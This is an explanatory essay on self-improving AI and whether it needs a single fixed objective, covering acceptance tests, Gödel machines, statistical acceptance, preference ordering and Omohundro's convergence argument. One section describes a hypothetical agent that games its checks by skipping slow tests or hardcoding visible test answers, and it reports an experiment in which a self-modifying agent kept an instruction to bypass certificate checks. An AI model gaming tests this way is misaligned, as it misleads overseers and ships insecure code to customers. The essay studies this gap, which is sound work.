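# Does self-improving AI need a single, fixed objective?

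## What "self-improvement" and "objective" mean

Self-improving AI is AI that changes its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), tools or procedures, or builds a successor, to improve performance. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and by 2026 leading AI companies were using their models to do a growing share of the work of building the next ones.

Whether a system has improved depends on what counts as better. An objective is whatever ranks outcomes, or versions of a system, as better or worse. It may be a test score, a number used to guide training, or an aim in a designer's head, and these can rank the same outcomes differently. The question is whether self-improvement requires a single objective that stays the same from round to round and that somebody can state.

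### The improvement loop

The basic procedure is to propose a change, test it, keep or discard it, and repeat. For example, a coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit software. Its tools are small programs, so it can edit them too. Suppose the agent often fails because its search tool returns too many irrelevant files, so it writes a new version that puts the relevant files first. A script then runs the agent with the new tool on 100 programming tasks that it has not worked on before. The agent solved 61 of them with the old tool and solves 66 with the new one, so the script installs the new tool. If the agent had solved 58, the script would have deleted the new tool. The procedure for deciding whether to keep a change is called the acceptance test.

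*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle more finely, into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and counts only changes that last. An agent that stores an instruction to run the tests before it submits any patch (a proposed code change) has improved itself, but a reminder for one submission is a temporary adjustment. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates methods that alter a deployed model's state from methods that use extra computing power on a single answer, although it calls both "self-improving". A coding agent that works for an hour instead of a minute may well solve its current task, but the extra time doesn't change the agent itself.

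The loop becomes recursive when the changes also make the system better at producing further improvements. The new search tool may qualify, since the agent also uses it to find its way around its own code, and so may write a better edit next time. A tool that only tidies the layout of finished patches would not. Pu and colleagues set a stricter condition, which they write as two equations:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where Bₜ governs the learning process A

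(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here *t* is the round number, *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback. The policy *h* is the model together with its prompts, memory and tools, which determine what the system does on its tasks. *B* is the set of choices that govern how the system learns *h*, such as the rule for selecting training examples, and *U* is the procedure that revises *B*. An agent changes only *h* when it learns to run tests before submitting its work. It changes *B* when it changes the rule for selecting its training examples. It changes *U* when it replaces the method for revising that rule, for instance by searching over several candidate rules instead of making one adjustment based on a count of failures. Only this last case meets the condition, because *U* then produces its own replacement.

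Pu and colleagues hold the task objective and the acceptance criteria fixed in all three cases, but their definition does not require this. *B* includes the training objective and can include the criteria for evaluating models, so the definition allows a system to rewrite part of the standard used to rank its own versions.

Companies use the term more loosely. Some apply it whenever AI contributes in any way to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects usages since 1965. In one of them, Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI compounds the labs' productivity.

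### Good's argument and present practice

The idea that such a loop might run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument assumes that a gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design, which the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates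 why this assumption matters by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each unit of improvement yields less than one further unit, the process fizzles out. At slightly more than one it grows steadily, and far above one it explodes. Good's definition compares machines with people activity by activity, so it gives no common score for judging whether a machine that gains at one activity and loses at another is "better".

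AI systems now carry out much of the middle of the loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for defects before they are merged. In one project, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

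Everyday use shows a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any measured area.

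Outside assessors agree that AI's autonomy in AI development is still limited. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but did not redact the main conclusions. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked across the industry in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* and found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. For now, then, people supply the top-level objectives.

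### Utility and expected utility

The most exact kind of objective is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Utility in this sense need not involve usefulness or pleasure. If an action could have several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

Suppose the coding agent must choose between two edits to its tools, and utility is the number of tasks it will solve out of 100. Edit A is a small repair that will certainly bring the score to 66. Edit B is a rewrite that is equally likely to raise the score to 90 or lower it to 30.

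Expected utility of A = 1 × 66 = 66

Expected utility of B = (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 30) = 60

An agent that maximises expected utility picks A. But suppose the customer will pay only for an agent that solves at least 80 tasks, so utility is 1 at 80 or above and 0 below. A then has an expected utility of 0 and B has 0.5, so the agent should gamble on the rewrite. The edits and probabilities are the same, and neither utility function ranks a lower score above a higher one. Under risk, the right choice depends on how much utility each outcome has, not only on how the outcomes rank.

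Many objectives are less complete than a utility function, which ranks any two versions of an agent or scores them equally. For example, a rule that accepts an edit only if the agent becomes no slower and no less accurate doesn't rank a fast, inaccurate version against a slow, accurate one.

### Four places where an objective can sit

The most visible objective is the acceptance test, since it decides which changes are kept. A second is the training signal, the reward or error measure that a training process uses to adjust a model's weights. For a coding agent, this signal may have been applied before the loop began, at the company that trained the underlying model. A third is the goal that the system itself pursues, meaning whatever its behaviour steers towards across different situations. Observers have to infer this goal from what the system does, and a simple system may have no stable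 goal at all. The fourth is the designers' intention, which is what they want whether or not they can measure it.

All four can differ in one agent. Suppose its designers want secure software that works for their customers. Their acceptance test is the share of 100 new tasks that the agent solves within a time limit, as judged by quick checks it cannot see. In training, the underlying model earned reward for passing all the tests it could see, quick and slow. Suppose also that training left the agent with a goal nobody chose, which is to finish each session as soon as possible with no failing test on the screen. Four possible edits to the agent's tools would fare as follows.

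| Edit to the agent's tools | Acceptance test | Training signal | Agent's own goal | Designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip any test that runs slowly | Better | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Skip all tests | Worse | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Write patches that return the exact answers the visible tests expect | Worse | Better | Better | Worse |
| Scan every patch for security holes | No gain | No gain | Worse | Better |

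No two columns match, even though every part of the loop worked as built. The loop keeps the first edit because it saves time and the hidden checks include no slow tests, but the resulting patches will break things for customers. It discards the security scanner, the only edit the designers would have wanted, because the scanner does not raise the score.

An experiment has produced something close to the first row. Pu and colleagues describe a test by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The benchmark contained tasks with self-signed security certificates, which no trusted authority vouches for. The modifying agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to bypass certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on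 a clean benchmark. Because the benchmark was poisoned on purpose, the test shows that a gap between a measure and its target can arise and persist, but not how often this happens. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it, concerns the same gap.

### Single, fixed and identifiable

Some objectives are single, fixed and identifiable. Anthropic gives each new model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as it can while the results still pass a set of correctness checks. This objective is single because the versions that pass are ranked only by speed, fixed because it stays the same from model to model, and identifiable because anyone can state it. The average speedup on this test rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs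 four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

In other cases, an objective can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the coding agent's acceptance test is a neural network that gives each edit one score, and engineers retrain it after every round on their latest ratings. The objective is single because one score decides whether an edit is accepted, but it is not fixed because retraining changes it. Nobody can state it either. The engineers can copy the network and run it, but its scoring criteria are spread across a great many weights.

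Now freeze that network, and add a second frozen one trained on ratings from customers. The script keeps an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises. This arrangement is fixed, yet it contains two objectives, neither of which anyone can put into words, and where they conflict it ranks neither edit above the other. (If the team decided to add the two scores together, they would become a single objective.)

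An objective can also be identifiable without being single or fixed. In January the team accepts edits that reduce running time and memory use, and in February it accepts edits that reduce crashes and make error messages clearer. It publishes each list, so everyone knows the current aims, but there are two at a time and they change every month.

We can test whether the team's objective is fixed by asking if the same edit, with the same effects, would get the same verdict in January and in February. Here it might not. This test is better than counting "satisfy the current list" as a single fixed objective, because one can redescribe any sequence of objectives that way. Every system would then have a fixed objective, and the question would not distinguish between them.

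The properties can also vary between the four places. The 100-task test may be single, fixed and easy to state, while the training signal changes with each new version of the underlying model. The agent's designers may have several aims, only partly put into words, and revise them as they see what the agent produces.

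## Whether improvement can be defined without a precisely stated objective

A loop that keeps some changes and discards others needs a way to tell them apart, but it is less clear how exact this has to be. Alexander Kruel, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, argued in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that it has to be very exact. He listed premises that must all hold before an AI could improve itself explosively, and one was that the AI has a precisely specified objective. (Another was that its goal stays stable as it changes.) His reasoning runs as follows:

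1. An AI will improve itself only if the benefit outweighs the cost, so it must do a cost-benefit calculation.
2. The calculation needs a measure of success.
3. Only a specific measure will give an answer, so the AI needs a well-defined utility function.

Kruel's example was computing the digits of pi. An AI that must find 10 digits has no reason to turn the universe into computing hardware, but one that must find 10¹⁰⁰ digits might. The target also matters for smaller changes, such as a rewrite that takes an hour and doubles the program's speed. An ordinary computer finds 10 digits in far less than a second, so the rewrite would waste an hour. But 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an AI with that target could use every available speed-up.

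So whether a rewrite is worthwhile depends on the objective. But the example doesn't show that the objective must be precise. Imprecise objectives like "a few digits" and "as many digits as possible" would lead to the same two conclusions.

Other forum users doubted that an AI needed a utility function at all. One replied that the AI could use any method of making decisions, such as trying to follow a few thousand rules whose weights shift according to what had recently primed it. Another thought that an AI might improve explosively whether or not its designers gave it a strict utility function. Neither explained which of these other methods would improve the AI rather than just change it.

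Kruel later put his point more strongly under his username XiXiDu, in *Risks from AI and charitable giving*. He argued that "optimization" is meaningless without well-defined goals, and that an instruction to maximise paperclips is not well defined because it leaves out how quickly and how economically to make them. An AI with only this instruction would have no reason to prefer a fast factory to a slow one. But this omission affects only choices that depend on speed or cost. An edit that gets more paperclips out of the same steel in the same time is still an improvement. A vague objective leaves some pairs of versions unranked, which is a much smaller problem than making "optimization" meaningless.

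One commenter on that post complained that Kruel had not explained why Gödel machines were either fallacious or irrelevant. Gödel machines are a good test of his argument because they are the purest case of self-improvement under an exact objective.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine's program can similarly prove things about its own code.

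The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher. Its objective is a utility function *u*, typically

u(s, Env) = Eμ[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its software, and *Env* is the state of its environment. *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the present time, and *T* is the end of the machine's life. Eμ is the expected value, given what the machine's designers know about how the environment behaves. So *u* is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Designers can choose another function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average, as long as they can write it in the machine's formal language. They can also include the details that Kruel found missing from the paperclip instruction. For a machine that must settle a mathematical conjecture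 as quickly as possible, Schmidhuber sets the reward at one divided by the time it takes to produce and check a proof.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, statements it takes as given. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, which events are rewarded or penalized, how the environment may respond, the machine's initial software, and *u* itself. They also include the standard rules of arithmetic and probability, so the machine can prove statements about uncertain outcomes.

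The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and gives more time to those with a higher prior probability. In phase *i*, every program whose probability *P* is at least 1/2ⁱ gets 2ⁱ × *P* steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. The programs cannot insert an invalid step, because they can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has observed in its own memory.

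The searcher is looking for what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. It compares two futures that differ at first in a single bit of memory, the switchbit:

u(switchbit = 1 at time t₁) > u(switchbit = 0 at time t₁)

If the bit is 1, the machine switches to a new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. If the bit is 0, the current software keeps running. The theorem therefore states that switching now yields more utility than not switching. Once the searcher proves the theorem, the machine switches if there is still time before t₁.

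This may sound short-sighted, since a much better program could turn up next week. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules that out. Given any *u* that the formal language can express, and assuming that the axioms are consistent, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The proof takes only a few lines. Not switching means continuing to search, so the utility of not switching already takes account of every program that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it. (Strictly, this step needs axioms that are true as well as consistent. A consistent but mistaken description of the environment could lead to a false target theorem.)

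For example, suppose the reward is the number of programming tasks solved, and the machine has 100 days left and solves 8 tasks a day. The searcher evaluates a rewrite that would raise the rate to 10 by deleting the searcher and using the freed computing power for tasks. Suppose also that if the searcher stays, it will find a way to solve 13 tasks a day after another 20 days, and that the axioms are strong enough to prove all this.

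Switch now = 10 × 100 = 1,000 tasks

Do not switch = (8 × 20) + (13 × 80) = 1,200 tasks

The target theorem is false, so the machine keeps its present software. A second rewrite also reaches 10 tasks a day but leaves the searcher in place. Switching to it yields (10 × 20) + (13 × 80) = 1,240 tasks, so the machine should switch. A rule based only on current speed would accept both rewrites, because 10 is more than 8.

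"Globally optimal" means optimal relative to *u*, the axioms and the initial search method, and the machine must skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. An improvement also does not always make the machine more capable. Schmidhuber notes that if the machine can earn reward only by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

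The machine can even rewrite *u*, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one. It might adopt a formula that ranks every future as *u* does but is faster to evaluate. It could not adopt a function that assigns huge rewards for achieving nothing, because those rewards have no value under the current *u*. A Gödel machine therefore has a single, identifiable objective, but it is fixed only in the sense that every change to it must be proved better by the standard of the current version.

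The Gödel machine has everything that Kruel's argument calls for, but this doesn't show that the argument is sound. The optimality theorem covers only machines that are given a utility function, so it leaves open whether a system without one could improve. The machine also doesn't discover its utility function, which Schmidhuber (2009) describes as "user-defined" in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts another design for a self-improving program to match the Gödel machine, likewise adds the utility function and the axioms from outside, as read-only data.

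### How precise a comparison has to be

The target theorem states only which of two utilities is higher, and Schmidhuber points out that the machine can prove it without calculating either one. Suppose the machine could double the speed of part of its proof searcher, and the change would take a negligible fraction of its lifetime. It can approve the change without knowing whether the rest of its life is worth a thousand units of reward or a million. In another of his examples, the machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that setting off now is better than going hungry without first working out the best route.

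A formal definition of improvement needs only grades that can be ranked. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) represents what the designers want as a score *J*, and counts program *q* as an improvement on program *p* if J(q) > J(p). The scores may be real numbers, "fail" and "pass", or any other ordered set of grades. The acceptance test, V(p, q), returns 1 to approve the change from *p* to *q* and 0 to reject it, without having to score either program. The paper also allows for a *J* that no program can compute, so an objective can be well defined even if nobody can measure it.

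Systems that learn from noisy data can rarely prove that a change will help, but they can estimate its effect. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence that the new version has a higher expected score than the old one. One of its tests counts the tasks that only the new version solves and those that only the old version solves, ignoring the rest. It then calculates how likely a result at least this favourable to the new version would be if a fair coin flip decided each of the counted tasks.

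The new search tool raised the coding agent's score from 61 tasks to 66. If the agent gained 5 tasks and lost none, the relevant chance is that of getting 5 heads in 5 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 3 per cent. If it gained 12 and lost 7, the score is still 66, but the chance of 12 or more heads in 19 tosses is about 18 per cent. At a threshold of 5 per cent, the tool passes the test in the first case and fails it in the second.

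Establishing even the direction of a difference can take many tasks. Wu and colleagues give a cautious formula for a more general test at the same threshold. By this formula, 530 tasks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 20 percentage points, but a gain of 5 points may take about 8,400. They also ran 2,000 simulations of a loop that adjusts a method of numerical integration. When the loop judged each change on just eight sampled tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. The objective was precise, since it was the share of 36 functions that the method could integrate to within a set error, and the mistakes came from measuring it on so few tasks.

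The statistical approach compares two versions on a chosen objective. Unlike the Gödel machine, it doesn't compare the whole future after switching to the new version with the whole future without the switch, so it cannot guarantee global optimality.

Numerical utilities matter more when the outcome of a change is uncertain. The coding agent described earlier had to choose between a repair that would certainly bring its score to 66 and a rewrite that was equally likely to bring it to 90 or 30. If a score of 30 has a utility of 0 and a score of 90 has a utility of 1, the rewrite has an expected utility of 0.5, so the repair is better only if a score of 66 has a utility above 0.5. The agent can't tell whether it does just from knowing that 66 is better than 30 and worse than 90. But it doesn't need an exact figure, because any value above 0.5 would favor the repair.

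### Changes that help on some tasks and hurt on others

A single score hides a further difficulty, which is that a change can raise performance on one task and lower it on another. Suppose version A of an agent scores 60 on each of two tasks, version B scores 70 and 65, and version C scores 80 and 50. One way to compare them is to give task one a weight *w* between 0 and 1, give task two the remaining 1 − *w*, and add up the results:

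A = 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60

B = 70w + 65(1 − w) = 65 + 5w

C = 80w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 30w

B is better than A on both tasks, so it beats A under any positive weights. C beats A only if *w* is more than 1/3 and beats B only if *w* is more than 3/5.

| Weight on task one | A (60, 60) | B (70, 65) | C (80, 50) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 66 | 56 | B, A, C |
| 0.5 | 60 | 67.5 | 65 | B, C, A |
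| 0.7 | 60 | 68.5 | 71 | C, B, A |

Suppose the agent's designers know only that task two matters at least as much as task one. They haven't settled on a value for *w*, but they know it is at most 1/2. That is enough to choose B, even though they don't know whether C is better than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) makes the same point about everyday choices. Someone who must choose among five objects and prefers one to all the rest doesn't need to rank the other four.

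Economists formally describe such half-specified objectives with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) calls this a multi-utility representation. One option ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set scores it at least as high. If the set contains every weighting from 0 to 1/2, B ranks above both A and C, but A and C are not ranked against each other.

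The more weightings the designers allow, the fewer pairs of versions they can rank. If they allow every weighting from 0 to 1, one version beats another only if it is at least as good on both tasks and better on at least one. This rule, called dominance, requires no decision about weights. It also prevents the loop from returning to an earlier version, because every change it accepts raises the sum of the scores.

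However, a loop that uses dominance often stalls. If an edit has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing no harm on each of 100 tasks, the chance that it harms none of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The outcome can also depend on the order in which proposals arrive. Starting from A, the loop would accept either B or a version D that scores 62 and 70, whichever came first, and then reject the other.

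The loop also needs a policy for pairs that it cannot rank, and the safe one is to keep the present version. If it instead accepts any new version that the present one does not dominate, it can end up worse on both tasks. Starting from B, it can accept C, which is better than B on task one, and then A, which is better than C on task two but worse than B on both. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed Gödel machine that switches as soon as it can prove that switching is at least as good as not switching. This is harmless because the machine's utility function ranks every pair of options, so a version that is not worse must be at least as good.

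Another way to avoid choosing weights is to keep whichever version wins on most tasks. Suppose three versions have these scores on three tasks:

| Version | Task one | Task two | Task three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Y beats X on tasks two and three, Z beats Y on tasks one and three, and X beats Z on tasks one and two. A loop that starts with X can therefore accept Y, then Z, then X again, and record three improvements. Banning old versions would not solve the problem. A new version that scores 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 also beats Z on tasks one and two, so the loop would accept it, even though it is worse than X on all three tasks. This is Condorcet's paradox, with tasks in place of voters. In the original, majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

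Even dominance can cycle if the loop treats small differences as ties, which is tempting when scores are noisy. For example, the scores of the same three versions could be rescaled so that 3 becomes 64, 2 becomes 62 and 1 becomes 60, with any difference of 2 points or less counted as a tie. X is then 4 points ahead of Y on task one and tied with it on the other two, so X beats Y. In the same way, Y beats Z on task two and Z beats X on task three. The result is still a cycle, but in the opposite direction.

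The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, in which someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and finds the balls equally attractive in every other comparison. A related problem in medicine is called "bio-creep", and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on it in updates to medical prediction models. If each version only has to be not much worse than the last, small losses can pass the test each time and add up.

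### Consistency without numbers

A loop can run on a circular rule, and each version will count as better than the one before, but the steps don't add up to progress. A circular rule also gives no answer when somebody has to pick one version out of X, Y and Z, since each of them loses to another. (A trader can exploit an agent with circular preferences, too.)

Gorno and Monteiro consider rules made up of verdicts of the form "*x* is at least as good as *y*". They show that if the options are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, and no chain of verdicts that includes a strict improvement leads back to its start, then some numerical index rises with every strict improvement and stays level between equals. The verdicts need not cover every pair or even be transitive, so a rule may rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* without comparing *x* with *z*. Programs are finite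 strings of symbols and therefore countable, so the result covers every possible version of a piece of software.

When there are finitely many versions and no ties, the index can simply give each version one point for every other version it beats, directly or through a chain. Under dominance, B gets 1 because it beats A, while A and C get 0. But dominance doesn't rank C against either of the others, so an index that gave C 5 would fit just as well. No one can recover the rule from the index, because two versions with the same number may be equally good or unranked.

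Designers can also fill the gaps in a consistent rule later without changing any of its existing comparisons. This follows from Suzumura's theorem, set out in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), that a set of comparisons can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if it contains no circle of the kind that Gorno and Monteiro exclude. How to fill a gap depends on why it is there. If the designers have not yet tested two versions against each other, more testing may settle the matter. If they have not decided how much each task matters, several answers may be open to them. They may also find that they can't weigh two aims, such as speed and security, on a common scale. In that case the theorem guarantees that a complete ranking is possible, but it gives them no reason to prefer one over another.

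Kruel could reply that a consistent loop still behaves as if it had a numerical objective. This supports a weak version of his conclusion, because some function always fits such a loop's verdicts. But the verdicts come first and the function is fitted to them, so nobody has to state it, compute it or even know it exists. Many different functions fit the same verdicts, and they can rank gambles such as the coding agent's rewrite differently.

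An ordering can also be complete and exact without corresponding to any utility function. Suppose that any gain on task one outweighs any loss on task two, and that task two only breaks ties. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the formula 101 × (task one) + (task two) gives the right order. But if they can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, Gorno and Monteiro show that no formula will work. Each score on task one would need a separate stretch of the number line, and there are more such scores than there are separate stretches. Real tests have a limited number of possible scores, so this problem would not arise in an actual loop.

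So the LessWrong commenters were right that an AI could improve itself by following rules instead of a utility function, as long as its verdicts stay consistent from one round to the next. Weights that shift with whatever primed the AI might not meet this condition. With a weight of 0.7 on task one, C replaces B by 71 to 68.5. If the weight then falls to 0.2, A replaces C by 60 to 56. The AI used a reasonable formula both times but ended up with A, which is worse than B on both tasks. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues' guarantee that accepted changes will probably never lower the score holds only if the objective stays the same throughout.

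The weights don't have to stay fixed, however. They could drift between 0.35 and 0.55 indefinitely, and the order would always be B, C, A. The loop needs an ordering that is consistent across all its rounds, but the ordering can leave some pairs unranked, and nobody has to give any version a numerical score.

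## Whether self-improving systems converge on one utility function

An AI that starts without a utility function might still acquire one as it improves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for this in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He argued that self-improvement pushes systems of every design towards the same architecture, an agent that maximises expected utility.

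### Omohundro's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Realistic goals conflict, so a system has to weigh them against each other.
2. If its preferences go round in a circle, it wastes resources.
3. A system that can inspect and change itself will find weaknesses of this kind and remove them.
4. A system with no such weaknesses behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates conflicting goals with a robot that plays both chess and checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to choose between the games. A utility function would settle the choice, but so would a simple rule such as taking turns. The argument therefore depends on what goes wrong without a utility function.

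Omohundro's simplest case is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving from city to city, using up time and energy. To put the loss in money, suppose the agent has $1,000, each move costs $100, and it always thinks the next city is worth the fee.

| Move | City | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Memphis | $1,000 |
| 1 | Chicago | $900 |
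| 2 | New York | $800 |
| 3 | Memphis | $700 |

After three moves the agent is back where it started and $300 poorer. After ten it is in Chicago with nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump. (An acceptance test that cycles through the same versions of a program wastes computing power in the same way.)

An agent that looks ahead can avoid this particular trap. Suppose it knows that it will get at most three offers and that refusing one ends the sequence. It would accept the last offer, from New York to Memphis, so if it leaves Chicago it will end up in Memphis with $700. It would rather stay in Chicago with $900. It therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up paying a single $100 fee for a city it prefers. For this reason, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter standard. The agent must end up paying for something it could have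 kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

The third step brings in self-improvement. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this weakness only if birds often met such bumpers. Markets also correct only the mistakes that somebody is currently exploiting. A system that can read its own code can look for weaknesses that nothing has exploited yet, and Omohundro expected it to remove them if the repair did not take too many resources.

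The last step also covers choices with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a certain horse wins, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it loses. The agent pays $1.20 for both bets and gets $1 back, so it loses 20 cents whether or not the horse wins. A bookmaker can exploit the agent in this way because its probabilities add up to 120 per cent. Omohundro claimed there is a theorem that an agent without either kind of vulnerability must act on a utility function and a consistent set of probabilities.

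If he is right, a self-improving system will end up with a single objective. He also expected the system to write this objective down explicitly, because later changes to its code could otherwise distort it.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Omohundro's last step adapts a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The theorem has four axioms:

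- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If it strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when Z happens otherwise in both cases.
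- **Continuity.** If it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y.

The coding agent's choice between a repair that guarantees a score of 66 and a rewrite that is an even gamble on 90 or 30 shows where the numbers come from. Keep the utilities at 1 for a score of 90 and 0 for a score of 30, and look for the gamble between those two scores that the agent finds exactly as good as a certain 66. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of 90,

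u(66) = (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

The repair's expected utility is above the rewrite's 0.5, so the agent should choose the repair. An agent's choices between gambles therefore determine its utility function as well as its ranking of outcomes. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

But the theorem contains nothing about wasted resources. It also doesn't imply that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent satisfying them calculates utilities. To get from "no vulnerabilities" to "maximises expected utility", Omohundro needed to show that breaking any of the axioms leaves the agent worse off.

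The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved that an agent must act as if it maximizes a utility function to avoid being exploited. Omohundro's version of the argument ignores completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, and so treats preferences without cycles as if they had to be transitive. An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but doesn't compare X with Z has no cycle for anyone to exploit, yet its preferences aren't transitive.

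Omohundro's version also leaves out continuity. Suppose a coding agent rejects any edit that raises the probability of deleting a customer's data, however small the increase and however large the gain in speed. It uses speed only to choose between edits that carry the same risk. This agent violates continuity because it prefers a slow, safe program to any gamble that might delete data. Rejecting many speed-ups leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

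Thornley checks the other results that AI safety writers have cited and finds similar gaps. Arguments from sure-loss bets, like those on the horse, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem links expected utility to avoiding strategies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

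Completeness requires more than choosing something when forced to. Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This second case is a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

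If researchers make an AI choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function to its choices, a gap in its preferences can look just like indifference. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the AI now reliably chooses it.

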